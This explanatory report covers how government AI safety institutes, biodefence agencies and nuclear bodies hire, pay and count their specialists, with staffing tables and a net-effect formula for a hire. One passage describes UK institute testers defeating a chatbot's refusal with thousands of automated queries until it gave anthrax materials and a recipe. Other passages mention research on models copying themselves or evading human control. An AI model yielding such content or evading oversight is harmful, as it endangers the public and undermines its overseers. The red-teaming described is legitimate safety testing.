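# Government employers of AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear expertise: how they hire, clear, keep and use specialists

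## What governments employ specialists for, and how to judge the effect of a hire

Some governments employ specialists to make catastrophes less likely or less deadly. The dangers include nuclear war, epidemics that begin with an attack or a laboratory accident and, since 2023, severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Three groups of employers do most of this work. AI safety institutes test AI models and advise ministers. Biodefence agencies develop medicines, regulate dangerous pathogens and respond to outbreaks. The nuclear complex consists of weapons laboratories, the agency that oversees them, and the bureaus that negotiate arms-control agreements and check other states' compliance.

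Most of these specialists could work instead at a company, a university or a nonprofit, and some of those employers work on the same risks. A government can therefore build a strong team without improving the field as a whole, if its recruits were already doing equally useful work and nobody takes that work over.

### AI safety institutes

One of the largest institutes is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and was then called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI says it was founded on the argument that responsible action on AI needs technical expertise "in the heart of government". In July 2026, the Prime Minister moved AISI from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, and split the old department's functions among several other departments,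 according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*.

The AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after companies release them, partly by red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times feature carried by The Indian Express, follows four of the institute's experts as they try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe after the testers ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions. The institute gives such results to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness. Other staff write evaluation software that anyone may use, award grants to outside researchers, and study whether models can copy themselves or evade human control.

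Specialists also advise ministers. In November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister about the growing risks from AI (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They found "significant limitations" in current safety techniques, according to extracts in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the directors had concluded AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained highly uncertain about this. He also asked the institute to publish the letter, and the institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

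*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British government's founding paper for the institute, gives two reasons for a government to test AI models itself. Developers have no common standard for testing their own models, and evaluations that touch on national security require very sensitive knowledge that, in the government's view, only governments can use. If the second claim is true, some specialists can do work in government that they could do nowhere else, which is the best general argument for hiring them.

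The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name, abbreviated CAISSI, in autumn 2026. Under the mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it acts as industry's main point of contact in the US government, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, and before its latest name change it had completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its budget is about $10 million a year,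 roughly an eighth of the British budget according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

The work of a government post seldom all contributes to safety. CAISI's mission, for example, also includes representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Time a specialist spends on this is not spent reducing risk, and anyone who thinks foreign regulation makes AI safer would count it as a loss for safety.

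### Biodefence agencies

Biodefence is older and more divided. In the United States, much of it belongs to the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the Department of Health and Human Services. ASPR includes the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which, according to ASPR's *Center for the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority*, works with industry partners on vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tools for pandemic influenza, emerging diseases, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents. Companies do much of the development, so a BARDA scientist has an effect largely by choosing and supervising other people's projects.

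The Federal Select Agent Program regulates "select agents", which are organisms and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or crops. Examples include the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, and the toxin ricin (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention run the programme jointly with the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service. Its staff write and enforce the rules, inspect laboratories, keep a national database and investigate possible breaches. They also make sure that everyone who works with the agents undergoes an FBI security risk assessment.

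ASPR also leads the national response to public health emergencies, according to its *Response Operations*. Its National Disaster Medical System sends teams to provide emergency and surgical care, identify and look after the dead, and care for animals. These teams respond to hurricanes and earthquakes as well as disease outbreaks, so only part of their work bears on catastrophic biological risk.

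### The nuclear complex

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons stockpile and for efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It relies on contractors for most of its work, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The largest contracts are management and operating contracts, under which a company or consortium runs a government-owned site and employs the people there. There are eight such sites, including the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore.

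Arms-control bureaus are much smaller and are part of foreign ministries; the American one is in the State Department. Their staff negotiate limits on weapons and judge whether other governments comply. They need enough physics and engineering to tell whether an inspection rule is workable, but they often depend on the laboratories for the technical methods.

Judgments about whether a job in the nuclear weapons complex reduces risk depend partly on prior beliefs. People who think deterrence prevents war will count maintaining warheads as a contribution to safety, while those who think the arsenals are themselves the main danger will not. People disagree much less about work to secure nuclear material or verify a treaty.

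### Who counts as government staff

The people who do this work have different relationships to the state. Civil servants, usually called federal employees in the United States, are on the government's payroll and subject to its pay scales, hiring rules and security requirements. The UK institute's staff are civil servants, though many come from technology companies and universities.

A contractor's employee is paid by a private body that the government pays. This is the normal arrangement for nuclear weapons work. When GAO examined the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in 2024, about 1,800 federal staff oversaw more than 55,000 contractor employees. The contractors do their own recruiting but have less freedom than ordinary companies. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) notes that NNSA must approve some additions to their benefits, such as paid paternity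 leave, and contractors told the auditors that waiting for approval can put them at a disadvantage.

Secondees work for one organisation while they keep their job at another, and they normally go back. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, an agreement of May 2026 makes staff exchanges possible between the UK institute and its Australian counterpart. A taskforce is a looser way to borrow expertise. NIST set one up to test AI for national security risks. Specialists from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health contribute to it, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. Borrowing of this kind also takes specialists' time away from another part of the same government.

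Fellows serve a fixed term, often a year or two. A programme selects them outside the agency's ordinary recruitment and sometimes pays them as well. Many are early in their careers, and for them the most important result of the post may be what they do afterwards.

Members of ASPR's disaster medical teams have regular jobs, and ASPR calls them up for emergencies, when they must be willing to stay on site for up to two weeks. They are legally "intermittent" federal employees, neither full-time nor part-time, and ASPR compares them to the National Guard and the military reserves. A surgeon on one of these teams can work at her hospital for the rest of the year, but an epidemic may strain the hospital just when the government calls her up.

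### Absorptive capacity

Absorptive capacity is the number of additional skilled people a field can put to productive work in a given period. Money and vacancies alone do not create it. A new evaluator of AI models needs a model to test, computing power, and someone experienced enough to judge the test's quality. In biodefence and nuclear work, a new hire may also need a clearance and a laboratory that meets the security rules. If any of these is missing, the hire adds very little to the field.

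Governments can supply resources that a small nonprofit would struggle to get. The UK institute, for example, has early access to unreleased models and priority access to public supercomputers. Each post with such access lets one more person do useful work. But a new institute also needs experienced people to lead its teams, and it will often recruit them from groups working on the same problem. When a senior researcher leaves a group of six, the group loses her research and may also lose its ability to train the next two recruits. Whether the field can use more people than before depends on whether the institute gains more capacity than the group loses.

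### A formula for the net effect

For a single hire, the comparison takes this form:

**net effect = G − (1 − r)P + A**

- **G** is the risk reduction that the person achieves in the government post.
- **P** is what the person would have achieved elsewhere in the same time, including any effect on colleagues.
- **r** is the replacement share, the fraction of the person's former work that a successor restores. At r = 1 the old employer loses nothing, and at r = 0 it loses all of P.
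- **A** is the change in what the person achieves afterwards. It is positive if government service brings knowledge or contacts that make later work better, and negative if the person's skills go stale or the old career is hard to re-enter.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the net effect depends on r. A researcher leaves a nonprofit for a two-year government post, where she reduces risk by 6 units (G = 6). She would have reduced it by 10 units at the nonprofit (P = 10), and her government experience adds 1 unit to her later work (A = 1). After six months the nonprofit finds a successor, who achieves four fifths as much per month as she did. The successor covers 18 of the 24 months, so r = 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The nonprofit loses 0.4 × 10 = 4 units, and the net effect is a gain of 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 units.

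If the search instead takes eighteen months and nothing else changes, the successor covers only a quarter of the period, r falls to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the nonprofit loses 8 units. The net effect is 6 − 8 + 1 = −1. The move now does harm, even though she is just as good at her government job, because her old job stays vacant for a year longer. With these values the break-even point is r = 0.3; in general it is r = 1 − (G + A)/P, provided P is positive. If G + A exceeds P, the hire is a gain even when nobody replaces her.

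Such a calculation can overstate the benefit of a hire in two ways. First, the nonprofit may find its successor at a similar group that then fails to fill its own vacancy. The loss has then moved to that group, and r is lower for the field than for the nonprofit. Second, the formula counts everything achieved in the post as the effect of the hire, which is right when the post would otherwise have stayed empty. If the runner-up would have achieved 5 of the 6 units, choosing this candidate added only 1, although creating the post may still have been worthwhile.

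When a recruit comes from an AI developer, people disagree even about whether P is positive or negative. Some think safety staff at these companies use access that outsiders lack to find and fix faults before they reach the public, so the models become less safe when those staff leave. Others think their work speeds up a dangerous race by making powerful systems easier to release and sell, a case that is easier to make for staff who make the models more capable. If P is negative, leaving the company is itself a benefit, and the benefit is larger if the company is slow to replace the recruit. The results below use invented numbers, with G = 6 and A = 1 as before.

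| Replacement share | Former work lowers risk (P = 10) | Former work raises risk (P = −10) |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.6 | +3 | +11 |
| r = 0.2 | −1 | +15 |

The dispute matters for judging real appointments. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she joined the UK institute. In September 2026 she became its vice-chair and also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). People who agree on every fact of her career could still disagree about whether P is positive or negative. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, went there after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, The Indian Express reports. He left no vacancy, and the company he might have joined probably hired another graduate, in which case r is high and P matters little, whatever its sign.

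Nobody measures any of the four terms directly. A catastrophe that doesn't happen leaves no record of who prevented it, so evidence on G comes from intermediate results, such as a safeguard that a company repaired or a breach that an inspector found. P concerns work that the person never did. Vacancies and successors give some idea of r, though a filled post does not prove that the work recovered. Later careers give some evidence about A, but they do not show how the same people would have done outside government. Even simpler facts about hiring often go unrecorded. In 2024, for example, GAO found that NNSA had not assessed which of its recruiting events yielded the most candidates.

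## How many people each government workforce has

The US nuclear weapons complex employs tens of thousands of people, the AI safety institutes employ a few hundred between them, and most biodefence employers fall in between. The size of these gaps depends heavily on which staff you count, because many of these organisations also maintain warheads, run ordinary public health services or promote industry.

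### The UK and US institutes

When the UK institute advertised for a director in June 2026, the recruiters said it had about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical (AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*). A month earlier, the New York Times feature on its red team had reported "roughly 100 employees". The institute is very unlikely to have doubled in size in a month, so the newspaper probably gave the number of technical staff, which matches the "100+" on the institute's website. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department at the time, also reported just over 100 technical staff in its annual report for 2025–26.

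The figure of 100 is the better measure of how many researchers and engineers the institute can put to work, since the other half of the staff work on policy, operations, delivery and national security. The total of 200 is better for comparisons with other agencies, which usually count their lawyers and administrators too. "Over 100" is only a minimum, so it is a poor measure of how fast the technical staff is growing.

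Neither figure includes people the institute funds but does not employ. Its Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems behave as intended, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams at universities and other organisations around the world.

Budgets are easier to get wrong than headcounts. The New York Times reported that the British institute has £360 million in government money (about $480 million at the article's exchange rate) and that its American counterpart will receive about $10 million "this year". The British figure is 48 times the American one, but it covers several years and the American figure covers only one.

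The annual figures give a much smaller ratio. The UK institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at the same exchange rate. DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* lists a smaller multi-year total of £240 million for the institute. According to DSIT's annual report, that money comes from a research budget covering the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, so it averages £60 million a year. If the £360 million includes this sum, the remaining £120 million covers other years or other budgets.

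Congress gave the US institute $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The institute also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, splits the loan over two years and puts the institute's funding for the current year at about $15 million.

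This explains why journalists have published different ratios. Transformer reports that the UK institute has almost six times the funding of the American one, which matches $88 million divided by $15 million. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, which fits a comparison of the $10 million appropriation with £60 million ($80 million) a year. Both ratios are reasonable, and they differ mostly because only the first includes the loan.

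The institute does not have the larger American sums reported in the news. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year for it, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute will eventually need something closer to $100 million.

The US institute publishes no headcount. The best available evidence is Transformer's statement that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, but Transformer doesn't give the British figure. If it used the 200 people in the director advertisement, the US institute had at most 66 staff in July 2026; if it used only the 100 technical staff, the US institute had at most 33. The Associated Press reports that some staff had left by November, but doesn't say how many.

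By Transformer's ratios, the British institute has up to twice as much money per employee as its American counterpart. It can spend some of that on grants and other costs besides salaries. An estimate of the American staff based on budget alone would therefore be too low.

Other agencies lend specialists to NIST's national security taskforce. These specialists add to what the US institute can do, but they belong in the headcounts of the agencies that pay them. Counting them in both places would overstate the government's workforce.

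### The EU AI Office and other institutes

The AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the EU's AI Act and promotes the European AI industry. In May 2024, three weeks before the office opened, the Commission announced that it planned to employ more than 140 staff there (Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024)). Once the office was running, the Commission said it had more than 125 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers and administrative assistants. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the same number and adds that the Commission had recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds and wanted another 35 people by the end of the year.

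By the summer of 2026 the office had about 145 people, according to a Commission official cited in *EU blir världens AI-polis*, an article in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS. So the office took about two years to grow slightly past the size the Commission had announced for its first day.

Only about a quarter of those people work on the most powerful models. Published counts of this group differ a little:

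- Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts 40 people on AI safety.
- Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 in the unit that evaluates models.
- tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico, counts 37 officials in the same unit, known as A3, which is one of six in the office.
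- Dagens PS has an estimate of about 35 from the AI researcher Théophile Touzet.

A few people joining or leaving could explain differences this small, and so could a slightly wider definition of safety work in the figure of 40.

Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission is expanding the AI Office with "an additional 38 people" to monitor AI companies. If all 38 are new recruits, the office will have more than 180 staff. But the existing safety unit is about the same size, so the article may be describing that team as it takes up its new powers. Until the Commission publishes a new total, adding 38 to the office's current 145 risks counting the same people twice.

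Vacancies for 2027 are even less certain. In July 2026 the Commission invited applications from contract agents, who are temporary staff, for the AI Office's enforcement team. It expects about 40 openings over the year, but they depend on budgets the EU has not yet agreed, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment (European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026)).

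The safety unit is small for its legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to models and order safety measures, and a company that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The UK institute has several times as many people but cannot compel a company to share anything, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, so its researchers depend on developers' goodwill. Staff counts don't reflect this difference, which may greatly affect how much each person can achieve.

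Good staffing figures are rare beyond these three. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up organisations like the British one. The New York Times journalists name seven: Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. Governments use the word "institute" for different things, from a laboratory with its own staff to a network of existing research centres, so counting institutes is a poor way to estimate how many people they employ. In 2024, Canada's government announced C$50 million over five years for its institute.

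### Biodefence and nuclear employers

Biodefence staff are hard to count because so many of them work for organisations with wider duties. When the US health department announced a reorganisation in March 2025, it said ASPR, its emergency preparedness agency, had about 1,000 people. That figure includes logistics and hospital-preparedness staff as well as the scientists and contract managers at BARDA, the part of ASPR that develops medicines. Members of ASPR's disaster medical teams work only when ASPR calls them up, so counting names on the roster gives a far larger workforce than counting hours worked.

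BARDA has a very large budget for its size. Congress gave it about $1.0 billion for research and development in fiscal 2024, and another $0.8 billion for Project BioShield, which buys medicines against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The research and development money alone is about 100 times the US AI institute's appropriation. Most of it goes to companies that develop the products, and their scientists aren't counted as government staff. Comparing budgets therefore greatly exaggerates how many more specialists the government employs in biodefence than in AI.

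Two departments share the Federal Select Agent Program, so a count by agency will miss some of its staff or count them only within a much larger total. The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland has several hundred more people. It studies defences against biological weapons and works on naturally occurring diseases.

In Britain, two much broader organisations do most of this work. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) handles infectious disease and other public health threats, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) does research for the armed forces. Each employs several thousand people. Dstl's site at Porton Down is the centre of British research on defence against chemical and biological weapons, but its other scientists work on subjects such as sensors, explosives and ships. Much of UKHSA's work is on everyday infections and vaccination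 programmes.

Nuclear staff are by far the most numerous. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has about 1,800 federal staff, and its contractors employ another 55,000 people, about 97% of the total workforce. The contractors' staff include almost all the people who design warheads or build instruments to detect nuclear material. The usual mistake in counting the nuclear workforce is to leave them out.

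NNSA's budget gives an idea of what these people do. Congress appropriated roughly $24.1 billion for fiscal 2024, including about $19.1 billion for weapons, $2.6 billion for nonproliferation and $1.9 billion for warship reactors. Most of the remaining $0.5 billion went to federal salaries and expenses.

Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs, builds and maintains the country's warheads with a staff of several thousand. It has been a public body since 2021, when the Ministry of Defence took it back from a private consortium. The transfer reclassified its employees as public sector staff, so a series of government headcounts that begins before 2021 will show a jump in nuclear staff caused only by the change of ownership.

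The State Department had a few hundred arms-control and nonproliferation staff before its 2025 reorganisation. That is closer to the size of an AI institute than a weapons laboratory.

### The figures side by side

The table gives the most recent figure for each employer, dated from 2024 to 2026. A dash means the figure is missing, not zero. "Several hundred" and "several thousand" are orders of magnitude, too imprecise for finer calculations.

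| Employer | Staff | Annual budget | Date and basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | about 200, over 100 of them technical | £66m | 2026, AI Security Institute |
| US AI institute | at most 66, possibly under 35 | $10m, plus about $5m from a loan | July 2026, derived from Transformer |
| EU AI Office | about 145 | — | August 2026, Dagens PS |
| EU AI Office, safety unit only | 36 | — | July 2026, Stan |
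| Canadian AI institute | — | C$10m on average | 2024, government announcement |
| ASPR, including BARDA | about 1,000 | — | March 2025, US health department |
| BARDA | — | $1.0bn, plus $0.8bn for Project BioShield | fiscal 2024 appropriations |
| US Army infectious disease institute | several hundred | — | order of magnitude |
| UKHSA | several thousand | — | order of magnitude |
| Dstl | several thousand | — | order of magnitude |
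| NNSA, federal staff | about 1,800 | $0.5bn for salaries and expenses | 2024, Government Accountability Office; fiscal 2024 appropriations |
| NNSA, contractors' employees | more than 55,000 | most of NNSA's $24.1bn | 2024, as above |
| AWE | several thousand | — | order of magnitude |
| State Department arms-control staff | a few hundred | — | before the 2025 reorganisation, order of magnitude |

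### Broad and narrow counts

A broad count includes everyone who works for these organisations, while a narrow count includes only people whose work is meant to make a catastrophe less likely or less deadly. The narrow count therefore excludes people who maintain weapons or run general public health services. The United States is the best place to compare the two counts because its government employs people in all three fields.

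On the broad count, NNSA and its contractors have about 56,800 people, ASPR has about 1,000 and the AI institute has at most 66. That is at least 860 people at NNSA and its contractors, and at least 15 at ASPR, for each person at the AI institute. If the institute has only 33 staff, both ratios double.

The narrow count can only be estimated roughly, from the budget, because nobody publishes the number of NNSA workers who do nonproliferation. Nonproliferation receives about 11% of NNSA's money, so if it has the same share of the workers, about 6,000 people work on it. That could be too high, since some of the money pays for work abroad and at universities, or too low, since the laboratories also do nonproliferation work for other agencies. Adding the State Department's few hundred people would hardly change the total. Comparing 6,000 people with 66 lowers the ratio from 860 to about 90.

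| United States | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (NNSA and contractors) | about 56,800 | about 6,000 |
| Biodefence (ASPR) | about 1,000 | fewer than 1,000 |
| AI (US institute) | at most 66 | at most 66 |
| Nuclear staff per AI staff member | at least 860 | about 90 or more |

Adding the British and European AI staff shrinks the gap further. The three AI bodies have about 410 people with the whole EU AI Office included, or about 300 with only its safety unit. The American nuclear workforce is then about 140 times as large on the broad count and 20 times as large on the narrow one. Both counts include the UK institute's policy and support staff, because the nuclear totals include such staff too.

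For people who count deterrence as risk reduction, the right nuclear number is much closer to 56,800. Using that number instead of the lower one makes the nuclear workforce more than nine times as large, a far bigger difference than any uncertainty about the size of the AI institutes makes.

A narrow count also shrinks the biodefence workforce, but by an unknown amount. It would exclude hurricane response staff and most of UKHSA and Dstl. Some of the remaining staff are hard to classify. Staff at a laboratory that identifies ordinary influenza every winter would also be among the first to identify a deliberate release, and no one can divide them between the two jobs in advance. A strict count would leave them out and so understate the number of people available in an emergency.

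The nuclear weapons and AI workforces are much closer in size in Britain than in the United States. AWE has several thousand people and the AI Security Institute has 200, so on a broad count the British nuclear weapons workforce is tens of times larger, rather than hundreds. Britain's nuclear programme is far smaller than America's, and its AI institute is at least three times as large as the American one.

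The same number of vacancies also matters more to a small workforce than to a large one. The 40 contract posts that the Commission hopes to fill in 2027 would double the EU's safety unit if they all went there, whereas 40 more people would barely change the total at NNSA's contractors. Dagens PS says the EU probably needs more than 150 people to supervise the most powerful models, and attributes the slow recruitment largely to the EU's fixed pay scales. To grow from 36 people to that number, the Commission would have to hire about as many people as the UK institute's entire technical staff.

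## How the UK AI institute hired quickly

The UK institute built a technical staff of over 100 in three years. When it began, its department had one researcher in frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). Because its staff have always been civil servants, it needed special permission to hire and pay them differently from the rest of government. It won more freedom over recruitment than over pay. Keeping specialists has been harder than its growth suggests.

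### From one researcher to over 100

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived in June 2023 to chair what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its parent department, DSIT, had roughly 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. He was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD to join that April. Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had over 50 years of combined experience.

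Political backing helped the Taskforce hire quickly. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who was to host the first AI Safety Summit that November, released a senior member of his own office, Oliver Ilott, to direct the Taskforce. The Taskforce also borrowed people while its own team was small. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, helped plan the research and left after about six months, and two founders of a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, came on secondment. Outside groups helped build the tests. By February 2024 the institute had more than 20 such partners, so its early work drew on more expertise than its own staff provided.

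| Date | Technical researchers | Combined years of frontier AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | — | over 50 |
| November 2023 | — | 150 |
| January–February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | — |
| June 2026 | over 100 | — |

The figures for the winter of 2023–24 come from Hogarth's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), and the figure for May 2024 comes from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Combined experience was the institute's main performance measure at the time. It favours senior appointments, since one person with ten years in the field counts as much as five people with two years each. It also doesn't account for how much time each person gives to the institute. Yarin Gal, the first research director, for example, kept his post as an associate professor at Oxford.

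Senior appointments probably made later ones easier. In July 2023 a potential recruit doubted that the Taskforce would ever hire someone like Geoffrey Irving, who had led AI safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving joined seven months later, and Hogarth cited him and three colleagues when inviting other researchers to apply. In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, partly to reach candidates there.

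Headcounts show that the institute grew fairly steadily, by a net of about three researchers a month. It gained 22 in its first eight months and at least 70 between May 2024 and June 2026. Hogarth had hoped for 50 to 60 researchers by the end of 2024, which would have required a net gain of three or four a month from May onwards. It is unclear whether the institute reached that number. *Our First Year*, a November 2024 review by the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, contains no staff numbers.

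### Exceptions to open competition

Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, departments must normally choose civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. They advertise the job publicly and judge all applicants against the same criteria. This guards against patronage, but it takes time and works only if good candidates are willing to wait.

AI specialists are used to going from application to onboarding in about a week, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that enforces the rule on open competition. A slow hiring process tends to lose the strongest candidates first, because they are the most likely to have another offer.

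The institute's formal competition for a director took about eleven weeks, from advertising the post in early June 2026 to announcing the result on 21 August. Shortlisted candidates had to do an informal interview, a take-home task, an exercise with staff and a final panel interview. Hiring a director naturally takes longer than hiring a researcher, but even half of those eleven weeks would be far longer than a week.

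Name-blind recruitment and standardised panels can also make it harder to identify people with rare technical skills, according to Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Name-blind recruitment hides applicants' identities to reduce bias, but in a small research field the best evidence of ability is often a list of papers, which is hard to show without the author's name.

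Section 12 of the Act allows the Commission to exempt appointments from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the exemption lets the civil service take part in a government employment initiative. The institute relied on the needs of the civil service. DSIT argued that the team had to start work quickly and that the rest of government did not have people with the necessary AI skills. The lack of skills elsewhere mattered because a department short of staff can often borrow them from another.

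The institute took its problem to the Commission in 2024, and together they piloted "class approvals". The Commission approves a type of role and a method of recruiting for it, and the institute can then appoint a small number of people within those limits. Candidates still go through several technical and behavioural interviews. In return, the institute reports on its appointments and the Commission monitors whether they meet the conditions.

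After the institute improved its assessments and reporting, which showed that it could follow the rules, the Commission expanded the pilot and let DSIT make more exceptions. The Commission has since introduced class approvals at other organisations. If they work there too, the benefit to government hiring could be much larger than the benefit to the institute.

There is less evidence of how much class approvals achieved. The Civil Service Commission does not say how many people the institute appointed this way or how long it took to hire them. It publishes a list of exceptions only for Pay Band 2 (director level in the senior civil service) and above. Judging by their base salaries, most of the institute's researchers are well below that level, so outsiders could not use the list to count them.

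The dates also mean that class approvals can explain only part of the institute's growth. It already had 23 researchers in early February 2024 and must have recruited most or all of them by other means. It still advertises research jobs openly, so class approvals supplement ordinary recruitment. For the post advertised in *Research Scientist, AISI* (2026), the AI Security Institute's talent team sifts applications against published criteria and then interviews the best candidates.

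That talent team is unusual for a government body. It looks for researchers at AI companies and start-ups and attends conferences to meet them, according to *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a 2026 job advertisement that still used the institute's old name, the AI Safety Institute. Each applicant has a "talent partner" who explains the assessment and how the institute sets pay. The deputy director must be comfortable leaving a post empty when the only available candidate is mediocre, which protects the quality of the team but slows growth.

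These measures don't shorten security vetting, which has its own timetable, and they didn't free the institute from civil service rules in general. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing to give it more power and independence. A statutory body outside the civil service might have been able to set its own recruitment rules. Two years later, the institute is still part of a government department.

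### What the technical allowance does

The AI Security Institute pays researchers a civil service base salary plus a technical allowance. The advertised bands below come from one of its 2025 job postings, and it still used the same figures for levels 4 to 6 in 2026.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total | Allowance as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £65,000–£75,000 | 45–52% |
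| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 | 50–55% |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 | 47–51% |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 | 45–49% |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 | 53% |

The allowance roughly doubles a researcher's pay. At level 7, the £145,000 total is £68,770 in base salary and £76,230 in allowance. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so promotion from one to the other raises only the allowance. These posts are outside the standard pay framework for government technology staff because they require expertise in frontier AI.

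In 2026 the institute advertised for a pay and reward lead at £44,620. A level 4 researcher has a slightly lower base salary, but the allowance brings their total pay to at least £85,000.

The department also contributes 28.97% of salary to a pension. The AI Security Institute puts this contribution at £24,624 for a researcher on £85,000, a figure that treats the allowance as pensionable. On that basis, a level 7 researcher would receive another £42,000 a year in pension contributions, bringing pay and pension to about £187,000. But the £24,624 figure may come from a template that applies the percentage to any advertised salary. If only the base salary counts, the contribution at level 7 is about £20,000.

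### Where the ceiling binds

The pay limit of £145,000 (about $195,000) applies to everyone except senior leaders. Many of the staff have turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, according to the New York Times feature on the institute's red team. Someone who could earn $2 million a year in industry would give up about 90% of it by joining at level 7.

The pay sacrifice is likely to be largest for the most experienced people. The institute's highest technical salary is only 2.2 times its lowest, while a company that pays some researchers millions has a much wider range. A recent graduate might lose little by accepting the institute's offer, but someone able to lead a research team would usually lose far more. Junior evaluators depend on such people, so the pay ceiling may limit how many junior staff the institute can absorb, as well as the quality of individual appointments.

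Some recruits also have to give up investments. The Taskforce applied DSIT's normal conflict-of-interest policy to all appointments. Hogarth, an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its valuation was approaching $900 billion. Few researchers own a stake like Hogarth's, but recruits from AI companies often hold shares, and selling them early could cost more than several years of lower pay.

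The allowance has also raised some researchers' pay above that of senior managers. In 2026 the institute advertised for a director at £100,000 to £162,500, a range that started below the minimum for a level 5 researcher. The deputy director who runs recruitment, finance and security earns £81,000 to £117,800, less than any researcher at level 6. If senior managers receive no allowance, a researcher who moves into general management could take a pay cut.

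The institute could probably afford to pay some specialists above the ceiling if the government allowed it. If 100 technical staff all earned £145,000, their pay would total £14.5 million a year, or 22% of the institute's £66 million budget. Pension contributions on the full amount would raise the total to £18.7 million, or 28%. A shortage of money therefore does not explain the ceiling, although higher pay would leave less for computing and for grants to outside researchers.

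### Keeping the people it hired

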